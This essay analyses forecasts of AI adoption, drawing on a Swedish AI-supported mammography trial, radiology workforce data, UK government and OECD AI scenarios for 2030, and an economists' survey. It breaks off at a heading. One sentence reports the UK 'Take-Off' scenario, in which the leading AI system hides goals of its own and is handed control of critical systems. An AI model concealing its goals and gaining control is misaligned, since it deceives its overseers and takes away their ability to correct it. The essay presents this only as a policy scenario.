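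Growing demand is a poor explanation of why AI has stayed in narrow use, though it does explain why radiologists are busy. Complex imaging in the UK grew by 9% in 2024–25, more than twice as fast as the workforce. Most departments said AI saved them nothing in that period, so savings from AI cannot have caused much of the growth. The Royal College of Radiologists attributes it to an ageing population and to clinical guidelines that call for more scans. The argument about demand is a forecast of what would happen if AI began to save time.

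### The Swedish screening trial

AI has begun to save a lot of time in breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, because one reader misses cancers that another would catch. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial at four screening sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

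*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the number of readings. After two years of follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the *interval cancers*, those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

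| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

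Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher). Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and the upper end of the interval is just inside that limit. The result is good evidence that a programme can safely drop most second readings, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The ecancer announcement *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as a reduction without mentioning that it was not statistically significant.

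The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, while only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Although chance affects both numbers, it looks as if most of the extra cancers would not have been found within two years without AI. Some would have been found at a later screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from July 2026, takes the more favourable view that the extra detection is a real benefit, because most of these cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help to settle the question, because women in the AI group should have fewer dangerous cancers next time if AI is finding them sooner.

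The trial also used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The 44% reduction is in the number of readings, and the reduction in hours may be different.

The trial's rule would change the routine of a screening programme. Readings fell from about 2.07 per woman to 1.15, so a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would need about 115,000 instead of 207,000. Managers would no longer roster two radiologists for every mammogram, and the AI score would determine which mammograms got a second reading. This would be system change within one part of radiology, although the woman's visit would stay the same.

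Some programmes have already made the change. Slides by the radiologist Ilse Vejborg (2026) describe a routine that began in the Capital Region of Denmark in November 2021. AI is the first reader for low-risk women and one radiologist is the second, while two radiologists still read everyone else's mammograms. Many Swedish regions have started too, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says there that the bar to starting is "rather low", because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. By contrast, factory owners who wanted the full benefit of electric motors often had to put up a new building.

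American radiologists usually read screening mammograms alone. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports a survey of 215 US breast radiologists in which about 47% said they had introduced AI for detecting cancer. They use it as a point solution, an extra check on their own reading. To cut readings as the Swedes did, an American clinic would have to remove its only reader, and Medicare would not pay for the screening.

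### A scenario set for 2016

A careful forecaster could have predicted much of this in 2016, because the failure of the earlier mammography software, the 2012 study of radiologists' time and the growth in scans after digitisation were all on record. Gans recalls that he and his co-authors examined Hinton's statement for their book *Prediction Machines* and listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing the image and overruling the machine.

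The three branches below all use the same measure, the share of radiologists' reading time that AI removes by 2026. The ceilings are invented for illustration.

| Branch | Ceiling | Cause of the ceiling | Indicator to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 90% | AI reads nearly everything, and people keep only rare or disputed cases | Insurers pay for reports that no doctor has checked |
| Redesign | 40% | AI sorts scans and drafts reports, but a doctor must still check each one | Departments change their staffing rules, for instance from two readers to one |
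| Confined use | 5% | Each device answers one question, so a doctor has to read the whole scan anyway | More departments buy AI, but readings per scan stay the same |

The 2026 evidence counts heavily against replacement within ten years. Medicare still requires a physician's final read, and employers are competing for radiologists. For most kinds of scan, the evidence supports the confined-use branch. The British census found AI in 75% of departments, mostly with no effect on workload, which closely matches that branch's indicator. Nobody seems to have measured the share of reading time that AI removes, so the 5% ceiling is untested. Breast screening in Denmark and parts of Sweden fits the redesign branch.

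A national total would hide that last result. Suppose breast screening takes up 10% of a country's reading time, and every clinic matches the Swedish reduction. AI then removes 4.4% of all reading time, which is under the ceiling for confined use even though one whole service has reorganised. The forecaster would have done better to write a separate set of scenarios for each kind of scan. In screening with two readers, AI could take over one reading without breaking the rule that a doctor must look at the scan, but most other radiology had no spare reading to replace.

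### How long confinement may last

Whether narrow use lasts depends on its causes, and general-purpose models affect some of them much more than others.

The limit of one finding per device now looks temporary. Aidoc's First Read drafts the text of a whole chest X-ray report. In June 2026 the FDA gave it a breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but is not an approval (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Aidoc has since studied it on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, using an independent radiologist who did not know which reports the AI had helped write. The product was still investigational in December (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026).

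There is some evidence that using AI to draft reports saves more work than using it for detection. Only 11% of British radiology departments use AI for drafting. Only 24% of those say it reduces their workload, but that is the highest figure for any use of AI in the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*.

It is less clear that general-purpose models will be reliable in unfamiliar hospitals. Training on more varied scans should help, but these models can also fail in new ways. Stanford researchers found that AI imaging tools can invent diagnoses for X-rays they never analysed, according to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*. A fluent but invented report may be harder to catch than a false alarm over surgical staples.

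Some cancers may also be very hard to see on the image. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study from January 2026, compared an older and a newer version of a commercial mammography system. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The figure for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. These results suggest that AI working alone may be near a plateau on this task, though the study tested specialised software and cannot rule out a better method.

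Better models make the rules on payment and liability more expensive to keep, but they do not change those rules. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that AI could already replace many radiologists if regulators allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system*. He would have AI read the scans first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful.

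The Swedish trial does not support Katz's plan, because a radiologist read every mammogram in it. His plan needs its own trial, in which nobody reads the scans that the AI marks as normal, and researchers count the cancers that appear later. Even a good result would not settle who is liable when the software misses a cancer.

General-purpose models could also take over some of radiologists' work other than reading scans. In Britain, 13% of departments use AI for staff rotas and 12% for referrals and appointments. Such uses would free some time but would not replace a radiologist who is advising a surgeon or carrying out a procedure.

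On this evidence, AI's narrow use in radiology over the past decade is more likely to be a delay than a permanent state, and AI is more likely to change how radiologists work than to replace them. AI has saved so little time mainly because each device looks for a single finding. Software that drafts whole reports removes that limit, but a doctor must still do the final read. The British census offers an early test. If drafting tools spread to most departments and three quarters of them still see no fall in workload, single-finding devices were not the main obstacle, and the forecaster should expect narrow use to last longer.

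## The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030

The radiology scenarios above were written with hindsight, but British officials have twice written AI scenarios in advance, for the year 2030. The Government Office for Science prepared *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) around the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and followed it with *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. The office advises ministers on science, and departments across government use its scenarios to test their policies. Both editions explain how the team chose its scenarios, so a reader can see how a confined branch can drop out of the set.

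### Where the method came from

Herman Kahn made scenarios a planning tool at RAND in the 1950s. He wrote out, step by step, how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, because there were no past nuclear wars to extrapolate from. Pierre Wack developed the method at the oil company Shell, where his team's scenarios prepared managers for the sharp rise in the oil price in 1973. Wack separated events that were already on their way from those that were uncertain. His example of the first kind was that once heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, a flood downstream will follow within days. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis. In the 1940s he looked for new kinds of jet engine by listing the parts of the problem, giving each part several possible forms and going through the combinations. Later analysts added a check for combinations that contradict themselves.

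### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science combined expert workshops with morphological analysis. Its team grouped 27 factors into five critical uncertainties: what AI can do, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. More than 70 experts contributed. Like Wack, the team included in every scenario the developments it considered close to certain, such as the leading models continuing to improve for the next few years.

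Next, the team gave each uncertainty two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the lower end of capability, AI improves gradually and still only responds to requests, with a person overseeing it. At the upper end, an early form of AGI sets its own goals and improves itself. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each make 32 combinations.

The team then compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on those, and the top five became full stories with events, turning points and consequences for the UK. The experts were choosing a diverse and interesting set, so their vote doesn't indicate which futures are likely.

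The stories also contain no new UK government policies, because officials are supposed to test policies against them. They include no largely favourable future, because most of the experts thought that a good outcome would need government action. These two rules suit a stress test, but they make the set a poor sample of possible futures. A world in which AI helps with a few tasks and little else changes would give officials few problems to solve, and would probably get few votes for being interesting.

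### A small consistency check

Experts at the workshops judged which outcomes fit together best. Three of the axes, capability, access and use, show how this check works. The experts matched high capability with controlled access, because the best models are likely to need data and computing power that only large companies can afford. They matched low capability with open access, because smaller developers could catch up if progress slowed. They also matched controlled access with high use, because large companies are better at getting the public to adopt a technology, and open access with low use, because misuse of open systems could turn people against AI.

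For illustration, suppose that a combination has a clash whenever it breaks one of these matches. The three axes make eight combinations:

| Capability | Access | Use | Clashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Open | Low | None |
| High | Controlled | High | None |
| Low | Controlled | High | Low capability with controlled access |
| Low | Open | High | Open access with high use |
| High | Controlled | Low | Controlled access with low use |
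| High | Open | Low | High capability with open access |
| Low | Controlled | Low | Low capability with controlled access; controlled access with low use |
| High | Open | High | High capability with open access; open access with high use |

If one clash rules out a combination, only the first two survive, and in both the level of use matches the level of capability. But none of the experts' four judgements directly linked capability to use. High capability with low use is ruled out only because the experts linked high capability to controlled access, and controlled access to high use. If two clashes are needed to rule out a combination, six survive, including both that pair high capability with low use.

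The result also depends on the choice of axes. The experts also matched high capability with less safe systems, and less safe systems with low use. A check on capability, safety and use would therefore have favoured high capability with low use, the combination that the check on capability, access and use removes.

The Government Office for Science must have applied a looser rule than rejecting every combination with a clash, because its scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI" has highly capable open-source models. It kept 13 of its 32 combinations (41%), compared with 25% under the strict rule here and 75% under the lenient one.

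A direct judgement that two outcomes cannot occur together removes a quarter of the possible futures. With five axes of two outcomes each, any two outcomes from different axes appear together in 8 of the 32 combinations. A workshop that decides high capability cannot go with low use therefore rules out all 8 futures in which a powerful technology stays confined.

### What changed in 2026

The first edition did not come out until April 2025, and its capability axis soon looked dated. AI systems had developed from chatbots that only respond to requests into agents that could plan and carry out long tasks, so they had already passed the axis's lower extreme for 2030. The Government Office for Science revised the evidence and rewrote all the scenarios. Rapid self-improvement, which the first edition had treated as a "wildcard" that was possible but unlikely by 2030, now drives one of the five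 main scenarios.

The new edition also adds labour displacement as a sixth critical uncertainty. The first edition included it under "use", which mixed up how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. With the two separated, a scenario can describe a country where nearly every firm uses AI and few people lose their jobs.

Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on every axis. The scores are relative to what seems plausible by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than in 2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use. Analysts check pairs of outcomes because six axes with five values make 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs. But the office describes how it went from 32 to 13 to 5 only for the first set of scenarios, and four of its five new scenarios were developed from old ones.

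| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(These are the scores in the scenario narratives. An annex gives Slow Burn 2 for access.)

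The scenarios follow three capability trajectories. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows, and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues until AI can do most of what a remote employee does. People stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear in Augmented Growth, while in Transformation Economy firms remove people from most cognitive work and unemployment rises to recession levels. In Take-Off, AI speeds up AI research and overtakes experts at virtually everything. The leading system hides goals of its own, and governments in an arms race hand it control of critical systems.

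### Slow Burn and Open Frontier

Of the scenarios, Slow Burn comes closest to a confined branch. Progress slows after 2028 because of limits on computing power, the design of current models and the data for specialised work. By 2030 AI writes nearly all code and handles well-defined tasks about as well as a competent human assistant. Skilled people are still better at open-ended work such as negotiating, setting goals and making sensitive judgements, and AI still needs a person to step in occasionally.

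Organisations use AI widely in this scenario but often limit what it can access and what it can do on its own. The Government Office for Science attributes these limits to public opposition, unreliable systems, legal liability and organisations that are slow to adapt. A shortage of computing power does not hold back adoption. The heaviest users are well-funded digital firms in finance, technology, professional services and the life sciences, while public hostility discourages some uses in healthcare, education and criminal justice. A fall in the market value of AI companies in 2028 temporarily slows the economy, and AI adds very little to growth.

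Job losses are limited to the most junior and routine roles, mainly in large companies and in fields such as software, customer service and accountancy. Some firms just hire fewer people instead of cutting jobs. Office work still changes considerably, even though this scenario has the lowest possible score for adoption. Many office workers spend the day supervising several AI agents, and they define problems and check results instead of carrying out tasks themselves.

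Slow Burn is also hard to test. The office says that in this scenario AI spreads at about the pace of electrification in the early twentieth century, and only a small proportion of firms integrate it successfully. By Devine's figures, electric motors' share of American factory power rose by about two percentage points a year from 1899 to 1909, and by nearly three a year in the next decade. About a quarter of UK firms used AI in 2026, so the same pace would bring the figure to roughly a third by 2030. But Devine counted horsepower rather than firms, and a firm that uses AI has not necessarily integrated it. If half of all firms used AI in 2030, mostly to draft emails, that could count as evidence both for and against Slow Burn.

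Open Frontier has almost exactly the same description of what AI can do, but adoption and labour displacement both score 3. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have nearly caught up with the models that companies keep to themselves. Firms adapt the open-weight models cheaply and often let them act with considerable freedom. AI spreads at about the pace of the internet in the early 2000s. Firms in technology, finance and professional services lay off junior staff and some middle managers.

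The two scenarios therefore show how much adoption might vary at the same level of capability, but they are less useful for explaining why. Cheap AI cannot explain much of the difference, because companies in Slow Burn also compete on price. Security concerns should reduce adoption in Open Frontier, where rogue AI systems cause service outages, since the office says elsewhere that people are more willing to use systems they consider secure. The remaining possible explanations for Open Frontier's higher adoption are that open models are easy to modify, the public is divided rather than largely hostile, and managers are more willing to let AI act alone.

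The last of these is measurable. The UK's AI Security Institute studied more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI models to outside tools and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces for finance increasingly allowed AI to take consequential actions, such as transferring assets, whereas earlier ones had only let it read and analyse data. This is some evidence for Open Frontier over Slow Burn, but it covers only one sector over eight months.

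### High capability with low adoption

No scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score below 4. The Government Office for Science lists this as a limitation of its scenarios, which "generally assume that higher capability is likely to drive higher adoption" because more reliable AI has more uses and earns more trust. It accepts that highly capable AI could still have low adoption if access were heavily restricted, or if organisational, legal and cultural barriers remained, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs.

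This assumption seems to have strengthened between editions. In 2023, the experts' best matches for high use were controlled access, safer systems and global cooperation. The 2026 edition adds capability, on the grounds that people and organisations are likely to use more capable systems more.

This is reasonable as a general tendency, but it can leave out a lot. In radiology, for example, better models may overcome the limits of devices that detect only one finding, but not the rule that a doctor must read every scan.

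If adoption is low in 2030, Slow Burn cannot help a planner tell whether the AI was too weak or organisations failed to change, because its AI is both limited and little used. A scenario with a capability score of 3 and an adoption score of 2 would separate the two causes. In that scenario, AI could reliably complete a month-long project, but insurers would refuse to cover work that no person had checked, and checking would take nearly as long as doing the work. Error rates that keep falling while firms give AI no more freedom would be a sign of this scenario. If firms gave AI more freedom soon after each improvement in reliability, the scenario would be wrong.

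Several versions can be drawn from the office's own list of assumptions. Its higher-adoption scenarios depend on AI being much cheaper than a person for the same job, on fast adopters beating slower competitors, and on employees and organisations changing how they behave. Any one of these assumptions could fail even as AI improves. Courts and public hospitals, for instance, face little pressure from competition.

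The scenarios exclude new UK government policies, so none of them could include a new law requiring a named person to approve certain decisions. They can include existing laws. In Augmented Growth, these laws help keep people involved in most tasks, but adoption is still high enough to produce an economic boom.

The strongest argument for leaving the combination out is that it may not last. Developers need income to pay for ever larger models, and if customers make little use of AI, investment should fall and progress should slow. This argument is weaker for a single country or profession than for the world as a whole, because spending on AI by software companies could fund further progress while hospitals and courts hardly changed.

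The gap affected planning at the Department of Health and Social Care. When it adapted the scenarios, the department took high AI capability as given and selected Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which all have adoption scores of 4 or 5. It kept adoption as a separate uncertainty, but redefined it as how deeply AI is built into the health system and whether this creates dependence on suppliers. Its workshops may therefore have restored some of the variation. Still, all three scenarios assume heavy use, and the experience of radiology departments suggests that a health service should also plan for AI that works well but saves little time.

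The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also wrote five scenarios for advanced AI. It left out futures without major disruption because it considers them unlikely, whereas the British officials left them out as a stated simplifying assumption. Calling such futures unlikely is a forecast, and it needs evidence about how often powerful technologies fail to disrupt the systems they enter. As the history of electrification showed, nobody has yet collected a fair sample of such cases.

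### The OECD's four trajectories

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, varied only AI capability in its scenarios. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four trajectories for the most advanced AI, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed research, interviewed nine experts and extended existing trends. According to the OECD's web page for the paper, the work contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026.

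The paper scores nine AI abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress stalls, those scores stay the same until 2030. If it accelerates, AI reaches 5 on everything except physical manipulation and robotic intelligence, where it reaches 4.

Each trajectory has a historical parallel. For stalling, it is the passenger aircraft, whose speed rose sharply from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Far more people fly today than in 1960, which shows that a technology can keep spreading after its capability stops improving. Hobbs and colleagues likewise expect existing AI to keep gaining users if progress stalls. They also note that rapid breakthroughs might coincide with slower adoption.

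The trajectories don't specify adoption, so a planner can add it. Combining four levels of capability with three of adoption gives twelve combinations, including high capability with low adoption. The planner then has to supply everything about the organisations that would or would not use the AI, which is the harder part of forecasting diffusion.

The trajectories do have numbers attached, which makes them easier to check than the British ones. The evaluator METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Hobbs and colleagues took 137 minutes as the longest software task that AI could complete half the time, with a doubling every seven months, and projected it to mid-2030 in four ways:

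| Trajectory | Assumption | Software task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Growth stops at twice the starting length | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days |
| Continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before | Over a month |

The third figure is easy to reproduce. The analysis uses information up to October 2025, and the 56 months from then to mid-2030 allow for eight doublings, one every seven months. That gives 137 × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes, or about 24 days of 24 hours each.

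AI had already passed the lowest of the 2030 figures when the paper was published in February 2026. The Government Office for Science cites a METR estimate of 12 hours for that month, three times the length at which the stalling trajectory levels off in 2030. The estimate is also well ahead of the trajectory in which progress continues, since doubling every seven months from 137 minutes would reach 12 hours only in about March 2027. The starting figure was on the low side, as the same paper reports 217 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, but starting from 217 minutes in October 2025 would still put the date in late 2026.

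The stalling trajectory is therefore wrong about software, but the evidence does not settle whether it is wrong about other abilities. It also has AI managing about three minutes of work on simulated robotics in 2030, which software results cannot test. One of the paper's variants, "Simple AI Agents", allows AI to handle more complex software tasks while most other abilities stand still. Hobbs and colleagues also mention that progress could be rapid until 2027 and then stop, which would leave AI much more capable than in the stalling trajectory they describe.

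This matters for forecasts of adoption because only some organisations are waiting for AI that can finish a day's work unaided. A software firm may reorganise when AI moves from four-hour to twelve-hour tasks, but a hospital that must pay a doctor to read every scan has less reason to. The British office adds that METR's figures come from well-structured tasks and do not determine how quickly anyone adopts AI.

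Slow Burn sets a higher minimum for AI capability, with AI completing software tasks that would take an experienced person days, but it had the advantage of being written a few months later. It also assumes that AI in 2030 is still poor at producing novel insights. Planners should check that assumption before using it, as they should have checked the OECD's four-hour figure.

### Scenarios without probabilities

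Neither organisation says how likely its scenarios are. Hobbs and colleagues think the future of AI is too uncertain for probabilities, although their nine experts' expectations of AI performance mostly matched the two middle trajectories. The Government Office for Science treats likelihood as outside the scope of its work and argues that no amount of data or calculation can resolve this kind of uncertainty.

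The British scenarios also cannot be averaged into an unconditional forecast as they stand, because they are not mutually exclusive. The office expects the real future to contain elements of all of them.

Readers form an impression of what is likely even when scenarios come without probabilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how scenarios affect experts' judgments about the possible futures of Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and of Japan. Working through detailed scenarios led the experts to raise their probabilities for many of the outcomes, until those for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The effect was greater among the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. Foxes were normally the better forecasters, but they were also better at imagining how each scenario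 might come true.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen. The Slow Burn scenario specifies outcomes on six axes. If each outcome had a 50% chance given that the ones before it came true, the chance of all six would be 1.6%.

An invented example shows how this can lower a forecast of little change. An expert gives a 70% chance that a profession will work much as it does now in 2030, and a 30% chance that AI will transform it. The expert then reads three vivid stories of transformation and gives them 25%, 20% and 20%, but lowers the chance of little change only to 65%. The total is 130%. Scaling the figures to add up to 100% puts little change at 50%. The expert has learned nothing new about the profession, but the chance of little change has fallen by 20 percentage points because transformation was presented as three separate stories.

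The British set has one story of limited disruption and four of greater change, so its readers may make the same error. The office encourages it by writing in its findings that commercial and security pressures drive "rapid and extensive adoption in most futures". The team selected those five futures for contrast, so the fact that most of them have heavy adoption is no evidence that heavy adoption is likely.

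Planners can reasonably reply to Tetlock that his experts were estimating probabilities, while a stress test is meant to find where a plan fails. Many organisations begin with too much confidence in a single forecast, as oil companies did before 1973. A method that makes neglected futures seem more real may correct this overconfidence while introducing a smaller error. If a policy works in all five scenarios, ministers can adopt it without knowing which scenario is most likely.

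Most policies cost money and help only in some futures. Suppose a retraining scheme costs £100 million and would save £400 million if AI displaced large numbers of workers, but nothing otherwise. It is worth the money only if the chance of large-scale displacement is above 25%. Whether officials fund the scheme or reject it, they are acting on an implicit estimate of that chance, and writing the estimate down would let other people challenge it.

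Planners can use a scenario exercise to find futures they have overlooked, including confined ones. Forecasters can then treat these futures as branches and assign each a probability, as economists did for the Forecasting Research Institute's three rates of AI progress.

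## Economists' forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute attached probabilities to its scenarios, unlike the British officials and the OECD. Between October 2025 and February 2026, its researchers asked economists and others how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were, and what would happen to the US economy in each case. They also asked for unconditional forecasts, which readers can check against the conditional ones.

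The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 401 members of the US public and 38 superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, but only about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to the more experienced and the North American ones. Weighting cannot correct for differences in interest in AI, and economists willing to spend a day forecasting it may have unusual views about it.

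### Three levels of capability

Each branch describes what AI can do at the end of 2030. These are some of the markers:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person 8 hours | AI can do almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Customer service | AI resolves most complaints, alongside staff | AI can replace nearly all staff, if customers accept it | No human agent outperforms AI |
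| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Rapid improvements to existing technology, such as solar cells | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some homes, with occasional help | Load one in any US home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

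The instructions to respondents defined the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios by AI's capabilities, not its adoption. Regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep organisations from using AI for everything it can do. A capability counts only if an AI system matches a professional's reliability and costs no more to run than the professional would earn in the same time.

This rule helps anyone forecasting diffusion because it removes two common reasons for not using AI. In the rapid branch, a firm that still employs bookkeepers cannot be doing so because the software is too expensive or makes too many mistakes. If growth stays low in that branch, either something else is holding back adoption or wide use of AI adds little to output.

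To get the weights, the researchers asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts voting at the end of 2030 on which branch best matched the world. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance of winning the vote, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The AI experts' figures were almost the same (38%, 46% and 16%), while superforecasters leaned towards slow progress (45%, 42% and 13%). Forecasts varied far more between individuals than between groups. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

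### What the economists expect

The table gives the economists' median forecasts for 2030. The last column averages the three branches using the economists' weights.

| | Latest figure | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth in output per hour worked | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
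| Growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 60.8% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% | 12.6% |

Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

The economists expect faster AI progress to raise economic growth and reduce labor force participation, but not dramatically. Five years of growth at 3.3% would leave the economy about 6.5% larger than five years at 2.0%. For 2050, their median forecasts under rapid progress are 3.5% for GDP growth, 4.0% for growth in output per hour and 55% for participation. US GDP growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, so even 3.5% is within historical experience.

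The dates partly explain why the 2030 figures differ so little between scenarios. The growth forecasts cover 2025 to 2029, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. If rapid progress came mostly in 2029 and 2030, it would have almost no time to affect growth in the forecast period. The 2050 forecasts allow enough time, but the scenarios don't specify what AI does after 2030, so two economists forecasting for the rapid scenario may have imagined very different technologies in 2050.

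The last row of the table is the closest thing in the survey to a forecast of adoption. In the rapid branch, AI outperforms every paralegal and bookkeeper at no greater cost, yet the median economist expects it to assist with only about a quarter of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. This is a forecast of slow diffusion, but it may leave out some of AI's use, because it covers only hours that people work and so excludes tasks that AI does entirely alone.

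Economists also cited slow and uneven diffusion most often as their reason for expecting only modest growth from powerful AI. Many pointed to the long delays with electricity, cars and personal computers, though there is no single rate in the history of factory motors that can be applied to AI. Others mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips, which could hold growth down even if firms adopted AI quickly.

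The researchers acknowledge that the economists may have stayed too close to past trends because the survey prominently displayed historical data beside each question. Still, the economists' unconditional forecast of 2.5% GDP growth is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts the researchers compared it with.

### Checking the forecasts for coherence

By the rule of total probability, a forecaster's expected growth should equal the average of their forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by the probability of each. The economists' median forecasts for GDP growth fit this rule almost exactly, but those for output per hour do not. The weighted average for output per hour is 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.5 + 0.140 × 3.2 = 2.4%, while the unconditional median is 2.0%, the same as in the slow scenario. In their unconditional forecasts, the economists seem to have overlooked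 the 61% chance they gave to moderate or rapid progress.

However, the rule applies to one person's mean forecasts, and these figures are medians across many people. Suppose three economists use only two branches, and each follows the rule perfectly:

| | Chance of fast progress | Growth if slow | Growth if fast | Unconditional growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 10% | 2% | 4% | 2.2% |
| Dan | 10% | 2% | 4% | 2.2% |
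| Eve | 70% | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |

The forecasters give fast progress an average probability of 30%, and their median growth forecasts are 2% if progress is slow and 4% if it is fast. Weighting these medians by the average probabilities gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6%, well above the median unconditional forecast of 2.2%. The two figures differ, even though nobody has made a mistake, because Eve, the forecaster most confident of fast progress, expects it to have no effect on growth.

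The rule can also fail for medians within a single person's forecast. Someone might give a 60% chance to a branch where growth is between 1.5% and 2.5%, and a 40% chance to one where it is between 7% and 9%. The mean is 4.4%, but the median is below 2.5%, because more than half of the probability is there. This probably matters little for the economists, whose branches are close together.

Rounding and chance could explain much of the gap in the actual survey. For output per hour, the lower quartile of the unconditional forecasts is 2.0%, the same as the median, so at least a quarter of the economists (after weighting) must have given an answer that rounds to 2.0%. When so many answers fall on one number, replacing a few respondents could move the median a long way. The median's 95% confidence interval runs from 2.0% to 2.5%, which includes the weighted average.

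The gap therefore doesn't prove that the forecasts were incoherent, but the institute's checks were too lenient to rule that out. One check flagged an answer only if the weighted average differed from the unconditional forecast by more than five times that forecast. If an economist's unconditional forecast was 2%, an average above the forecast would be flagged only if it exceeded 12%. The researchers excluded an answer only if the unconditional forecast was outside the range of the three conditional ones. An economist could give rapid progress a 90% chance, forecast 2% growth under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress, and still pass with an unconditional forecast of 2%.

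### What the economists disagree about

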